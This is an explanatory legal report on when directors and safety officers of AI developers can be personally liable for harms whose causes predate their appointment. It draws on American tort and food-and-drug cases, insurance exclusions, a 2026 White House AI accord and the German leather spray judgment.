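# Personal liability of AI developers' directors and safety officers for harms that began before their appointment

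## How the law reaches a company officer, and the dates that matter

Directors and officers are personally liable when they must answer with their own money, liberty or career for something that went wrong at their company. A director is a member of the board, which supervises the company and appoints its top managers. An officer is a senior manager, such as the chief executive, who runs all or part of the company. Companies that develop AI also put someone in charge of assessing and reducing the risks of their models. In this report, "safety officer" means anyone in that role, whatever their job title.

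Directors and safety officers come and go while products stay in use. A chief executive may take over a model that a predecessor released, and a new safety officer may find a worrying test report that nobody acted on. Inherited harm is harm whose cause, such as a design choice or a release, predates an officer's appointment. No single rule determines the new officer's liability for it. Most of the case law comes from older industries such as food, cars and banking, and the outcomes depend on the type of legal action brought against the officer and the order in which a few events happened.

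### Why the company usually pays

A company is a legal person, so it owns property, signs contracts and pays damages in its own name. If an engineer carelessly ships something dangerous, the company is liable because it employs the engineer. The chief executive is not liable on that basis, because she is a senior fellow employee and not the engineer's employer. Rules on defective products also fall mainly on the business that makes or sells the product.

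AI developers have already faced many lawsuits. Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, list claims over data scraping, misleading statements to investors, biased hiring systems, and defective products that allegedly led to violence, suicide and addiction. They write that officers and directors are not normally personally liable for their company's violations unless they were directly involved or completely neglected their supervisory duties.

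The corporate form shields shareholders from the company's debts and officers from liability on its contracts, but it does not protect an officer who personally commits a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence. Otherwise a director could injure people and leave them to claim against a company with no money left.

### Taking part in a wrong

The simplest exception covers officers who commit the wrong themselves. New York courts hold officers liable for torts they commit or take part in, even when they acted for the company's benefit. Delaware law goes a little further, in that an officer who encourages or directs a tort can be liable without carrying it out, but merely knowing about it is not enough, according to *Superior Court Explains When Officer Is Liable For Tort*, a note by the law firm Morris James on a 2015 business dispute.

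Under English law, a person who causes someone else to commit a wrong shares liability only if they knew the essential facts that made it wrongful. The UK Supreme Court set out this rule in *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024), and held that directors have no special immunity. The lower courts had held two directors of a clothing company jointly liable for its trade mark infringement, although nobody had found that they knew of the problem. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that. The knowledge requirement applies even where the company's own liability is strict, meaning that it needs no proof of fault. Liability for defective products is often strict too, so the ruling gives some comfort to an executive who helped to sell a model without knowing what was wrong with it, but much less to one who goes on selling it after finding out.

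### Failing to act

Liability for inaction is harder to establish, because an omission, or failure to act, counts only where the person had a duty to act. Claims against a newcomer who inherits a dangerous product will usually be of this kind, since somebody else made the original decision.

The Supreme Court of California's *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Assn* (1986) deals at length with directors' personal liability. In 1980 a wave of thefts and burglaries hit a large condominium complex, and in April a burglar broke into Frances T.'s home. She and her neighbours asked for better outdoor lighting in May, and she asked again in August, but the board of the owners' association did nothing. She put up her own lights, and the board ordered her to remove them. Because they shared a circuit with the original lights, she could comply only by switching off both sets. That night an intruder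 raped and robbed her.

The trial court dismissed her claims against the individual directors. The Supreme Court revived the negligence claim, with two justices dissenting in part. It held that directors can be personally liable if they authorised, directed or took part in the wrong, or if they negligently failed to deal with a hazard under the board's control that they knew, or reasonably should have known, could injure the claimant. The claimant must also show that an ordinarily prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they reasonably relied on expert advice, reasonably delegated the decision or opposed it. The ruling concerned only whether the claim could go ahead, so no court had yet found these directors negligent.

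The second test does not depend on who created the hazard. The judges relied on an older sawmill case, in which a manager warned the company's president that a line was badly secured and might fall, as it had once before. The president took no precautions, the line fell, and he was personally liable to the person it hurt, regardless of who had rigged it. By the same reasoning, a director who joined the Village Green board in August 1980 would have faced the same dark courtyards as her colleagues, though with less time to act.

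A director's general authority over a company's affairs does not create a duty to every outsider the company might hurt. The director must have a link to the particular danger. Courts have also mostly confined this kind of personal liability to physical injury, so an officer may be more exposed to liability when an AI model gives a patient lethal advice than when it wipes a customer's accounts.

Chief Justice Bird, in a separate opinion, looked more closely at where a duty to act comes from. She pointed to a principle of agency law under which someone who takes on a task that the company needs done to protect other people, and then fails to do it, can be liable for physical harm if the company or the victim was relying on them. A safety officer's job closely fits that description. This was one judge's reasoning, but it suggests that the person hired to reduce risk may be more exposed to claims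 from injured outsiders than a finance chief of the same rank.

### Duties to the company, and statutes that name officers

Directors and officers also owe duties to the company itself, separate from their duty not to injure strangers. Boards rarely sue their own members, so shareholders often sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. Under the duty of oversight in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors and officers must set up reporting systems in good faith and respond to warnings.

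Some statutes also place a duty directly on the holder of a particular post, and courts have interpreted others to cover senior managers. Under the US responsible corporate officer doctrine, for instance, an officer who had the authority to prevent or correct certain regulatory crimes can be convicted of them without proof that the officer knew about them.

The consequences for an officer depend on who brings the case. A prosecutor seeks a conviction, with a fine or prison, and must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. An injured person seeks damages and only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Damages in a derivative suit go to the company, not to the people its product hurt. A regulator may fine an officer or ban them from running companies, often even if no one was injured. One accident can lead to all of these cases, and winning one does not end the others, so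 an officer acquitted by a jury can still lose their career to a ban.

### Five dates

Disputes over inherited harm depend on five dates: the design or release decision, the appointment, the officer's first knowledge of the danger, the injury and the departure. In an invented example, a developer releases a model in March and appoints a new safety officer in June. In August she reads a test report showing that the model gives dangerous advice about drug doses. A patient follows the advice and dies in October, and the officer resigns in December.

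The October death is a later injury, because the company released the product before the appointment but it hurt someone afterwards. Under the California test, the argument would be about what she could have done between August and October, and whether she had the power to withdraw or change the model. There would probably be a second argument about whether she should already have known in June and July. A new officer needs some time to read the files, but there is no fixed number of weeks for this. The executive who approved the release in March could still be liable for taking part in it, even after leaving the company.

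If the death instead happened in May, before she took office, it is a past injury. Nothing she does in June can prevent it, so a claim that she caused it should fail. She can still commit a new wrong, such as destroying the test report or lying to investigators, but being liable for that would not make her liable for the death.

The later-injury case can be stronger for AI because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off at any time, so the company still controls the hazard long after release. A developer that has published a model for download cannot recall the copies, but it can still warn people.

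A continuing violation is a breach of law that starts on one date and goes on until someone ends it. Breaches of reporting duties are likely examples. California, as Fontenot and colleagues explain, requires frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general models, above a threshold that each law sets) to report critical safety incidents to a state office. Suppose an incident happened in April, nobody reported it, and a new safety officer took over after the deadline. Whether she is in breach depends on the wording of the statute. If the breach was complete once the deadline passed, only the old management committed it. If the duty to report continues, she may be in breach from the day she becomes responsible for reporting.

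Liability for harm that began before an officer's appointment is different from retroactive law, which punishes conduct that was lawful when done. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal statutes. Retroactivity depends on whether the law came after the conduct, not on whether the officer was appointed after the cause of the harm. If a new officer ignores a known danger in September, any rule they break is one that was in force in September. Officers can fairly object to being blamed for a predecessor's decision that they could do nothing about, but their objection is that the law is punishing the wrong person, not that it changed after the event.

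### Who ends up paying

Officers seldom have to meet these claims from their own savings alone. Indemnification is a company's promise to pay its directors' and officers' legal costs and, within limits, damages they owe. The Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023) sets different rules depending on who is suing. When an outsider sues, the company may cover legal costs, judgments, fines and settlements if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in the company's interests or at least not opposed to them. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful, though a conviction does not by itself prove bad faith.

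In a derivative suit, by contrast, the company may pay only the officer's legal costs, because any damages would be owed to the company itself. If the court finds the officer liable to the company, the company needs a judge's approval to pay even those costs.

Several rules help people who join late or leave early. The company can pay an officer's defence costs during the case if she promises to repay them if she is found not to qualify for indemnification. It must reimburse the costs of a director or senior officer who wins, including one who has since left. If the company's charter or bylaws grant a right to indemnification, the company cannot withdraw it after the events in question unless the provision already allowed for that.

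A bankrupt company's promise to indemnify its directors and officers is worth little, which is one reason companies buy insurance for them. Delaware lets this insurance cover liabilities that the company could not lawfully indemnify. But a policy can exclude acts before a given date, and that exclusion can also reach some later acts.

BankUnited, a Florida bank holding company, was already in serious trouble when it sought insurance in late 2008. An insurer offered a policy for $350,000 that excluded claims arising from wrongful acts before 10 November 2008, or one for $650,000 without that exclusion. BankUnited chose the policy with the exclusion and asked for double the coverage limit. With the higher limit and a further exclusion, the price came to $700,000. In early 2009, about $46 million in tax refunds went to BankUnited's subsidiary bank with its officers' approval. Both firms had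 collapsed by the end of May, and the administrator of the bankruptcy plan pursued two of the officers over the transfers.

In *Clifford A. Zucker v. U.S. Specialty Insurance Company* (2017), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that an insurer owed nothing for wrongful transfers made after its policy began. The transfers were wrongful because the parent company was insolvent, and it was insolvent because of risky lending before November 2008. The court held that this connection was enough under Florida law to exclude coverage. *Arising Tide for Insurers*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields, points out that insurers can use the phrase "arising out of" to exclude conduct that continues past the cut-off date.

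The same court set a limit a year later. A bank's board had decided to renovate foreclosed properties instead of selling them as they were, and the insurers argued that earlier bad lending barred coverage of the claim. The court ruled against the insurers because the later acts were not "inextricably linked" to the earlier ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *Eleventh Circuit Holds Prior Acts Exclusion Does Not Apply to Claim*.

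The BankUnited wording should worry someone joining an AI developer. It excluded claims arising from earlier wrongful acts by any insured person, so a newcomer might lose cover for their own decision to keep an old model running because of what a predecessor did. Policies differ, and both rulings concern failed banks, so this is a risk to check for rather than a settled result.

### The posts at AI developers

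On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which roughly outlines who does what. Infosecurity Magazine names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. All are chief executives except Brockman, who is OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

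Five of the six co-founded the company they signed for, while Pichai became chief executive of a business that others had built. So at these firms, harm that began before a person's appointment is for now less of a problem for chief executives than for the safety staff and board members who joined later.

The accord gives those people four layers of work. Companies are to run internal controls on their models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three layers and makes sure someone fixes the problems. A safety officer would normally sit in the first or second layer, but the accord assigns the work to teams and doesn't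 require any named individual to answer for it.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The National Law Review notes that it carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and leaves open who counts as an independent auditor and what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Stricter rules may follow. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions safety audits in Illinois, a new process in California for validating AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress built on similar principles.

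Even without penalties, the accord could affect a lawsuit, because under it named directors receive warnings on dates that a court can later establish. A company that follows it will find it hard to argue that its board did not know. A director who joins the committee next year will find the earlier reports on file, including some about models released before she arrived.

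## United States v. Park: food and drug crimes without proof of knowledge

For most crimes, the prosecution has to prove that the accused knew what they were doing or intended it. The main American food and drug statute, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, is an exception. It bans the sale of food and drugs that are adulterated (contaminated, or kept where they might become so) or misbranded (sold under false or misleading labels). A basic violation is a misdemeanor, a minor crime that carries up to a year in prison, even if no one knew about it. An intent to defraud or mislead makes it a felony. The responsible corporate officer doctrine grew out of two Supreme Court rulings on who in a company commits the misdemeanor.

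### From Dotterweich to Park

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the defendant was president and general manager of a firm that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company over two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of an adulterated drug. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. An appeals court overturned his conviction, reasoning that the penalties in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act were meant for the drug dealer, which was the company. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that a dishonest business might treat fines as a licence fee if only companies paid them. It held that everyone with "a responsible share" in the unlawful transaction committed the offence.

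Dotterweich also argued that the jury could not convict him because it had not found the company guilty. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the jury's reasons did not matter, whether it had been careless, had struck a compromise, or had preferred to punish the person responsible instead of adding to the firm's running costs. An officer can therefore be convicted even if the company is not. The justices declined to say which employees have a responsible share, and left that to prosecutors, trial judges and juries.

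The question arose again thirty years later, at a much larger company. John Park was president and chief executive of Acme Markets, a national food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In November and December 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse, where they found droppings along the walls, gaps under the doors and a hole chewed in a bale of lime Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972, saying that the rodents had obviously been there for a long time and that staff had either missed or ignored them. By March the warehouse was cleaner, but a second inspection still found rodent activity and contaminated food.

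Prosecutors brought five counts against Acme and Park, four based on the first Baltimore inspection and one on the second. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said that in a company of that size he had to leave sanitation to others. After the January letter, he had spoken to the vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with it. Park said he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination, he admitted that he was responsible for sanitary conditions across the company, that mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, and that the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on every count, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

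An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park without finding that he did anything wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction in 1975 by six votes to three.

### The test and the powerlessness defence

Under Chief Justice Burger's majority opinion, the prosecution must prove that a violation occurred, such as contaminated food being held for sale. It must also prove that the officer's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that they failed to do so. It does not have to prove that the officer knew about the violation or was personally involved. A job title alone is not enough, because the jury has to consider the officer's authority over the particular conditions that led to the charge.

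The officer can argue in defence that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation. They must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that they did have the power. Burger wrote that the Act requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but not what is "objectively impossible". Park's lawyers never asked for a jury instruction on powerlessness, so the Court did not decide whether he was entitled to one. In a footnote, the Court suggested that he would have struggled with this defence, because even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, a chief executive might still be able to deal with elementary hygiene in 16 warehouses.

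Park's main defence was that he had reasonably relied on his subordinates. The appeals court thought the trial judge should have kept the Philadelphia letter from the jury. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the letter undercut that defence by showing that Park had reason to doubt his system of delegation before anyone inspected the Baltimore warehouse.

Justice Stewart, writing for the three dissenters, mostly accepted the majority's account of the law, which he read as a negligence standard. He objected that the trial judge had not given the jury that standard, and paraphrased the judge's instructions as "You must find the defendant guilty if you conclude that he is guilty."

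The test works only where a statute creates this kind of offence, so the proposals to borrow it for AI executives would need legislation.

### An officer who has just arrived

Park was convicted over a sanitation system he had not designed. In his closing speech, the prosecutor reminded the jury that, by Park's own account, the system dated from "long before he got there", but that Park had also accepted that changing it was his job. The system "that he didn't change" had then failed once in Philadelphia and twice in Baltimore.

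The Supreme Court quoted this speech with approval, as evidence that the jury had understood the case to be about Park's authority and not his rank. The speech is the closest the ruling comes to addressing inherited harm, but quoting it did not create a holding on that issue. Park based his defence on delegation, not on the age of the system, and the FDA had written to him personally 19 months before the first Baltimore inspection. How the test applies to someone in their first weeks in the job therefore mostly has to be inferred.

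Suppose a drug company ships a contaminated batch in March and appoints a new chief executive in June. The offence, introducing the batch into interstate commerce, was complete in March, when she had no authority to prevent it. She could not promptly correct it in June because the drugs had already gone. The provisions used in these cases punish shipping bad goods or spoiling them while they are held for sale, not failing to recall them, though a prosecutor might argue that correcting a shipment includes recalling it. Her position would be the same if patients fell ill in July, because the offence does not require an injury. In Park, the government never had to show that Acme's food made anyone sick.

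An infestation in a warehouse continues until someone cleans the building or takes the food off sale. In Park's case, prosecutors charged the conditions found in late 1971 in the first four counts and those found in March 1972 in a fifth. A president who joined Acme in January 1972 would probably not have been liable on the first four counts. The fifth, however, would have concerned a building already under her authority.

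It is harder to say whether she could have pleaded powerlessness in March, because the Supreme Court set no grace period. The facts of the case are only a rough guide. The second inspection came between five and nine weeks after the FDA's January letter, and the jury convicted Park on the March count even though Acme was making progress. But Park, unlike a newcomer, had been on notice since the earlier problems at Acme's Philadelphia warehouse.

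Strictly, powerlessness depends on what an officer could do, not on what she knew, so weeks spent reading the files do not obviously help her. How long she can claim it should depend on how long the quickest effective step takes. Replacing a warehouse's doors and windows could take months, but a chief executive can have its stock taken off sale in an afternoon. A newcomer with that authority can probably claim powerlessness for a few days. One who needs the board's permission might have longer, if she asks for it.

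### Hansen: time in office and the power to stop pollution

Three managers of a chemical plant raised both issues, time in office and lack of power, in *United States v. Hansen* (Eleventh Circuit, 2001). The plant, in Brunswick, Georgia, used mercury to make bleach and caustic soda. In 1989 and 1990 the company built a wastewater system that could treat 35 gallons a minute, half the capacity it had reported to the state regulator. Contaminated water collected on the floors where people worked and sometimes ran out the door. After the parent company filed for bankruptcy in 1991, there was little money for repairs.

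Christian Hansen founded the parent company and ran it until its board removed him in April 1993. His son Randall, an executive vice-president since 1992, then served as interim chief executive until November. Alfred Taylor managed the plant from February 1993 until he resigned in July, and Christian Hansen then managed it until the autumn. A jury convicted all three of conspiracy and of environmental offences dating from late May 1993 to early February 1994. Christian Hansen received nine years in prison, Taylor six and a half, and Randall Hansen just under four. On appeal, each argued that some or all of the violations were outside his tenure or his control.

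Randall Hansen's position was the closest to that of an incoming chief executive, but he already knew about the problem. In February 1992 the plant manager had warned him in writing that, without extensive work on the treatment system, the plant could run for only a few days before it would be wilfully breaking the rules. Hansen argued that under bankruptcy law he could neither close the plant nor pay for the repairs without other people's approval. His argument had some merit, because major spending needed the consent of the board, the creditors' committee and the bankruptcy court, and requests for money to deal with the wastewater usually failed. When two managers recommended shutting all or part of the plant in the spring of 1993, he came back and told them, "They won't let me do it."

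The Eleventh Circuit still upheld his convictions. He ran the business from day to day and received daily reports on the plant. The judges saw no indication that he had asked the board or the bankruptcy court to close it, which seems inconsistent with what he told the two managers. They thought he had apparently misled the board and the bankruptcy court into believing that the plant was complying with environmental law, and said that bankruptcy does not excuse a company from that law. An officer who needs someone else's permission to act should probably ask for it in writing and disclose the problems in the request.

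Christian Hansen argued that he had no authority between his removal in April and his start as plant manager in mid-July, and none after his replacement took over in October. The court answered that he knew in June about the water running out of the building, and that from July he had told staff to store wastewater in old oil tanks. It held him responsible for violations that continued after he gave up the job because they "occurred at his direction".

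Soon after resigning, Taylor had returned as a project engineer on condition that he would have no managerial duties. The court upheld his convictions for that period too, based on his actual work, which included directing other employees' work on environmental and safety problems and supervising the release of overflow. The jury had convicted both Hansens on all twenty counts of exceeding the plant's water discharge permit, but Taylor on only four.

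The case is an imperfect guide to Park because these offences required knowledge. The court also assessed the arguments about service and power mainly under the ordinary rules on aiding and abetting, asking whether each man's acts had furthered the violations. On the hazardous waste counts, the trial judge gave the jury a version of the responsible corporate officer test. The defendant had to have a responsible relationship to the violation and the power to prevent it, and must also have "acted knowingly in failing to prevent, detect or correct the violation".

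The Atlantic Legal Foundation urged the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Eleventh Circuit had stretched a doctrine made for misdemeanors to cover serious felonies. The added requirement of knowledge addresses part of that objection. But it is hard to see how anyone could knowingly fail to detect something, and a jury might well read such an instruction loosely.

### Prison for what an officer should have known

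Park paid $250 in all, so the Supreme Court did not have to consider whether an officer could go to prison without knowing of the violation. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced that question after a salmonella outbreak. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Judge Murphy recounts in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) that tests of the hens and barns began to come back positive for salmonella in 2006 and did so increasingly often. The company tested its eggs once, in April 2009, and found no salmonella. It did not test them again or keep any off the market before July 2010, when a federal rule on egg safety took effect.

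Officials estimated that about 56,000 people fell ill that year. Inspectors found live and dead rodents and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. The company pleaded guilty to felonies that included bribing an inspector. The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanor, as responsible corporate officers, and the prosecution accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

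The DeCosters appealed, arguing that imprisonment without guilty knowledge violated their constitutional right to due process. Business groups filed a brief supporting them. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* case page, the groups argued that the Supreme Court had allowed fines for officers in this position, but that due process ruled out prison for a strict liability offence.

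The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Other courts had refused to let people go to prison merely because an employee broke the law, but Murphy said those cases were different because officers under Park are liable for their own failure to prevent or remedy a violation. Jack decided which barns to test, Peter coordinated much of the work on salmonella and rodents, and neither claimed to have been powerless. She agreed with the trial judge that they "knew or should have known" about the risks. She also held that a crime without a mental element can satisfy due process if the penalty is relatively small, the conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation, and Congress intended it. She considered three months in prison a small enough penalty, and the court had earlier said the same of a year.

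Judge Gruender agreed with the result but read Park as requiring proof that the officer was negligent, partly because he thought that prison would otherwise raise serious constitutional problems. Judge Beam dissented, pointing out that nobody at the company had known of the contamination, that the egg safety rule had applied only from July 2010, and that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. Murphy cited a 1943 appeal in which another court upheld the same three-month sentence for a company president who shipped adulterated eggs, but Beam thought later Supreme Court decisions had superseded it. In September 2016 the full Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the case, although three of its judges voted to do so, according to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied Food and Beverage Company Executives Face Risks of Prosecution*. The law firm also notes that the FDA had removed from its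 procedures manual a requirement that executives know of and take part in a violation before they are prosecuted.

Two of the three judges thus relied on the DeCosters' negligence, but only Gruender insisted that the law requires it. His reading would be much better for a newcomer, because the jury would ask what a careful person in her place would have done by that date, which would allow her a reasonable time to find out what she had inherited. A chief operating officer who joined Quality Egg in late July 2010 would have had a fair argument. One who joined in January would have had a weaker one, because she would have found some four years of positive tests in the files. If negligence is not required, a newcomer has only the powerlessness defence.

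Judges since Dotterweich have given much the same reply to the broader complaint that this is unfair. Consumers cannot inspect a warehouse or a barn, while the people who run the business can, and they chose to take the job. Burger conceded that the demands on them were "perhaps onerous" but thought the public was entitled to no less from people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" over products that affect health. In 1948 the Senate voted for a softer rule that would have punished only wilful or grossly negligent violations, but the change was dropped in negotiations with the House.

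When the harm began before her appointment, the reply that an officer volunteered for the risk is convincing if she had a chance to investigate the company before accepting the post. It is much less convincing if her predecessors hid the test results, because she did not knowingly volunteer for that danger and, on the strict reading of Park, her ignorance is no defence.

### Losing the right to work in the industry

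A misdemeanor conviction can have far more serious consequences for an officer than the sentence. Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell were senior officers of Purdue Frederick when it marketed the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding and agreed to pay about $600 million, and the three men pleaded guilty to misdemeanor misbranding. They admitted that they had the authority to prevent the misrepresentations or correct them promptly, but not that they had intended any fraud. Each received a $5,000 fine, probation and community service, and had to give up pay he had earned at Purdue (Fleder, 2012, *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives*).

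A few months later the US Department of Health and Human Services barred them from federal health care programmes for 20 years, which it later cut to 15 and then 12. The statute allows exclusion for a misdemeanor "relating to fraud". The men argued that their offence contained no element of fraud, since the prosecution had not needed to prove that they knew of any wrongdoing. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012) the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument because the statute covers the conduct behind a conviction, and the company they led had admitted fraud. The judges also saw no serious due process problem, because exclusion is not a criminal penalty and the government may refuse to deal with officers who failed to stop a fraud "on their watch".

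In *Michael Friedman v. Kathleen Sebelius*, the court found that the department had never used this provision to exclude anyone for more than ten years, and sent the case back for it to justify a twelve-year ban. Chief Judge Sentelle would have upheld the ban in full, while Judge Williams thought the department had misread the statute and should have to reconsider whether it could exclude the men at all.

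The D.C. Circuit's reasoning in the Purdue case is in some tension with the later decision in DeCoster. The Eighth Circuit accepted prison without proof of knowledge partly because it saw no sign that the DeCosters would suffer anything beyond their sentences. The D.C. Circuit had accepted a further sanction, which the Purdue executives called career-ending, because it was not part of the sentence. An officer can therefore lose a challenge to a prison sentence partly because the court sees no sign of further harm, and then lose a challenge to a further sanction because it is separate from the sentence.

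The phrase "on their watch" gives newcomers some protection because it ties the ban to an officer's own period in charge. But the Purdue executives' admission covered prompt correction as well as prevention. An officer who joins during a fraud and has the power to stop it could face the same ban for not doing so. Fleder warns that a guilty plea may not settle the matter, because several agencies can each exclude an officer and it is unclear which of them the officer should bargain with. He expects that uncertainty to lead more executives to go to trial.

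## The German leather spray case: the duty to recall products already sold

German prosecutors can charge a failure to recall a product as the ordinary offence of causing bodily injury, whereas the American food and drug offences do not clearly punish such a failure. The leading authority is the 1990 *Lederspray-Urteil*, or leather spray judgment, of the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest court for ordinary civil and criminal cases. The court upheld the convictions of four managers.

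Companies in Germany can face regulatory fines, but criminal law applies only to people, so prosecutors must identify the individuals responsible. According to Arslan's *Grundfragen der strafrechtlichen Produkthaftung (insbesondere Kausalität und Garantenstellung)* (2010), Germany's highest criminal court had not worked through the basic questions this raises for dangerous products before 1990. A prosecution of managers at the maker of Contergan, a sleeping drug that harmed unborn children, had ended without a verdict.

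### The injury reports and the special meeting

The company made sprays for treating leather and sold them through two subsidiaries, one supplying shoe and leather shops and the other supermarkets and chemists. From late autumn 1980, customers reported coughing, fever and trouble breathing after using the sprays. Doctors usually found fluid in the lungs. Some patients went into intensive care, though most recovered fully.

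The company tried to find the cause by elimination. It found no manufacturing fault in the returned cans. It reversed a recent increase in silicone oil, then removed the oil, and in March 1981 returned to its former supplier of fluorocarbon resins. The reports continued, now about both subsidiaries' brands. In mid-April the company stopped making and selling some of the sprays, but it resumed within days because its own laboratory had found nothing.

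On 12 May 1981 the parent company's four managing directors, who ran it jointly, held a special meeting about the injuries. The group's chief chemist told them that tests had given no sign that the sprays were toxic, and that there was therefore no reason for a recall. He proposed outside tests and better warnings on the cans. The directors agreed, and decided to consider a sales stop, a recall or a public warning only if the tests revealed a "real product defect" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The heads of the two subsidiaries heard about the decision afterwards and adopted it for their own brands.

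More customers fell ill, and the new tests did not identify a harmful substance either. The recall began on 20 September 1983, after the federal health office and the health ministry intervened.

### Charges before and after the meeting

The regional court in Mainz convicted two of the parent company's managing directors and both heads of the subsidiaries. A third managing director had died, and the fourth faced separate proceedings. The convictions covered 42 injuries.

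| When the injury happened | Where the can was | Injuries | Offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 14 February 1981 and before the meeting | Already with dealers | 4 | Negligent bodily injury, by omission |
| After the meeting | Already with dealers by the date of the meeting | 28 | Dangerous bodily injury, by omission |
| After the meeting | Made or distributed after the meeting | 10 | Dangerous bodily injury, by a positive act |

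On 14 February the company learned of one particular injury, and the convictions do not cover anyone hurt before then. They are for negligence up to the meeting and, after it, for a form of intent in which a person recognises that harm is possible and accepts it. The managers had wrongly believed that they had no duty to order a recall, but the judges thought this mistake was avoidable.

The two parent company managers each received a suspended prison sentence of 18 months, and the head of the shoe-shop subsidiary received a suspended sentence of one year. All three were also fined for the earlier injuries. The head of the supermarket subsidiary received only a fine. Each subsidiary head was held responsible only for his own brand.

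The regional court had also fined the chief chemist for aiding the managers by informing and advising them badly, but the BGH acquitted him. He is the nearest equivalent in the case to a safety officer, since he assessed the danger but could not order a recall.

### How selling the spray created a duty

The defendants could be convicted on the omission charges only if they had a legal duty to prevent the harm. The Mainz court derived that duty from civil law, which requires manufacturers to monitor their products after selling them. The BGH saw some merit in this but relied on a criminal law principle called *Ingerenz*, under which anyone who wrongfully creates a danger must prevent it from causing harm.

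The managers had put sprays on the market that were dangerous in normal use. There were too many injuries to blame on a few faulty cans. The court considered the marketing wrongful because the law generally forbids people to endanger others' health, and a consumer goods statute banned the sale of household articles that could damage it.

The manager in charge of chemicals objected that the sales could not be called careless until the May meeting at the earliest. The judges replied that the duty to recall did not depend on the sales having been careless. The earlier conduct determines only who has to act, and the crime is that person's culpable failure to do so.

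Arslan reports strong criticism of this step. Joerg Brammsen argued that the court had reduced wrongfulness to merely causing harm, and that the constitution's protection of bodily integrity is not a general prohibition that binds everyone. Winfried Hassemer thought that a duty based on risky earlier conduct was too vague for criminal law. They have a point, because a manager who sold a product in good faith acquires a duty that a bystander does not have. But he is not punished for the sale, and he is much better placed than a bystander to limit the damage. According to Hefendehl's lecture notes, *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 2)*, most German lawyers accept that dangerous earlier conduct can create a duty to act.

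The managers had to recall the sprays because better warnings on new cans could not protect people who had already bought old ones. They were not allowed to wait for chemists to find the harmful substance, or to rely on the health authorities' view that milder measures were enough. They also could not put the cost of a recall first, since leather sprays brought in only about 6 to 8 per cent of the parent company's turnover. The court suggested that a recall might not be required if consumers risked only minor harm and the recall could ruin the company.

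The duty was not entirely new, because the same judges had earlier upheld the conviction of a food wholesaler's managing director who failed to recall spoiled almond cake.

### An unknown substance and a collective vote

The defendants argued that nobody had shown what made people ill. The BGH held that the court only had to find that something in the sprays had caused the illnesses, even if no scientist could name the substance or explain how it worked. The Mainz judges had ruled out other causes with the help of experts. Patients' illnesses and recoveries had followed a very similar course, and animals exposed to the same recipes had suffered comparable lung damage.

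Erich Samson, one of the scholars Arslan discusses, argued that proof by elimination works only if every possible cause is known. Hassemer wanted courts to acquit where there was concrete doubt. The leather spray findings are less vulnerable to this objection because the animal tests are direct evidence against the sprays. The BGH (1995) kept this approach in a later case about wood preservatives, although it set aside those managers' convictions.

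Each of the parent company's managers ran his own division, but the BGH held that a series of injuries from a mass-produced product concerned all of them. None could order a recall alone. They decided by majority, and if the others outvoted the chemicals manager, the chairman of the supervisory board had the final say. The BGH therefore held that each manager had to do everything possible and reasonable to obtain a joint decision to recall the product, correcting the Mainz court's assumption that each could have carried out a recall himself.

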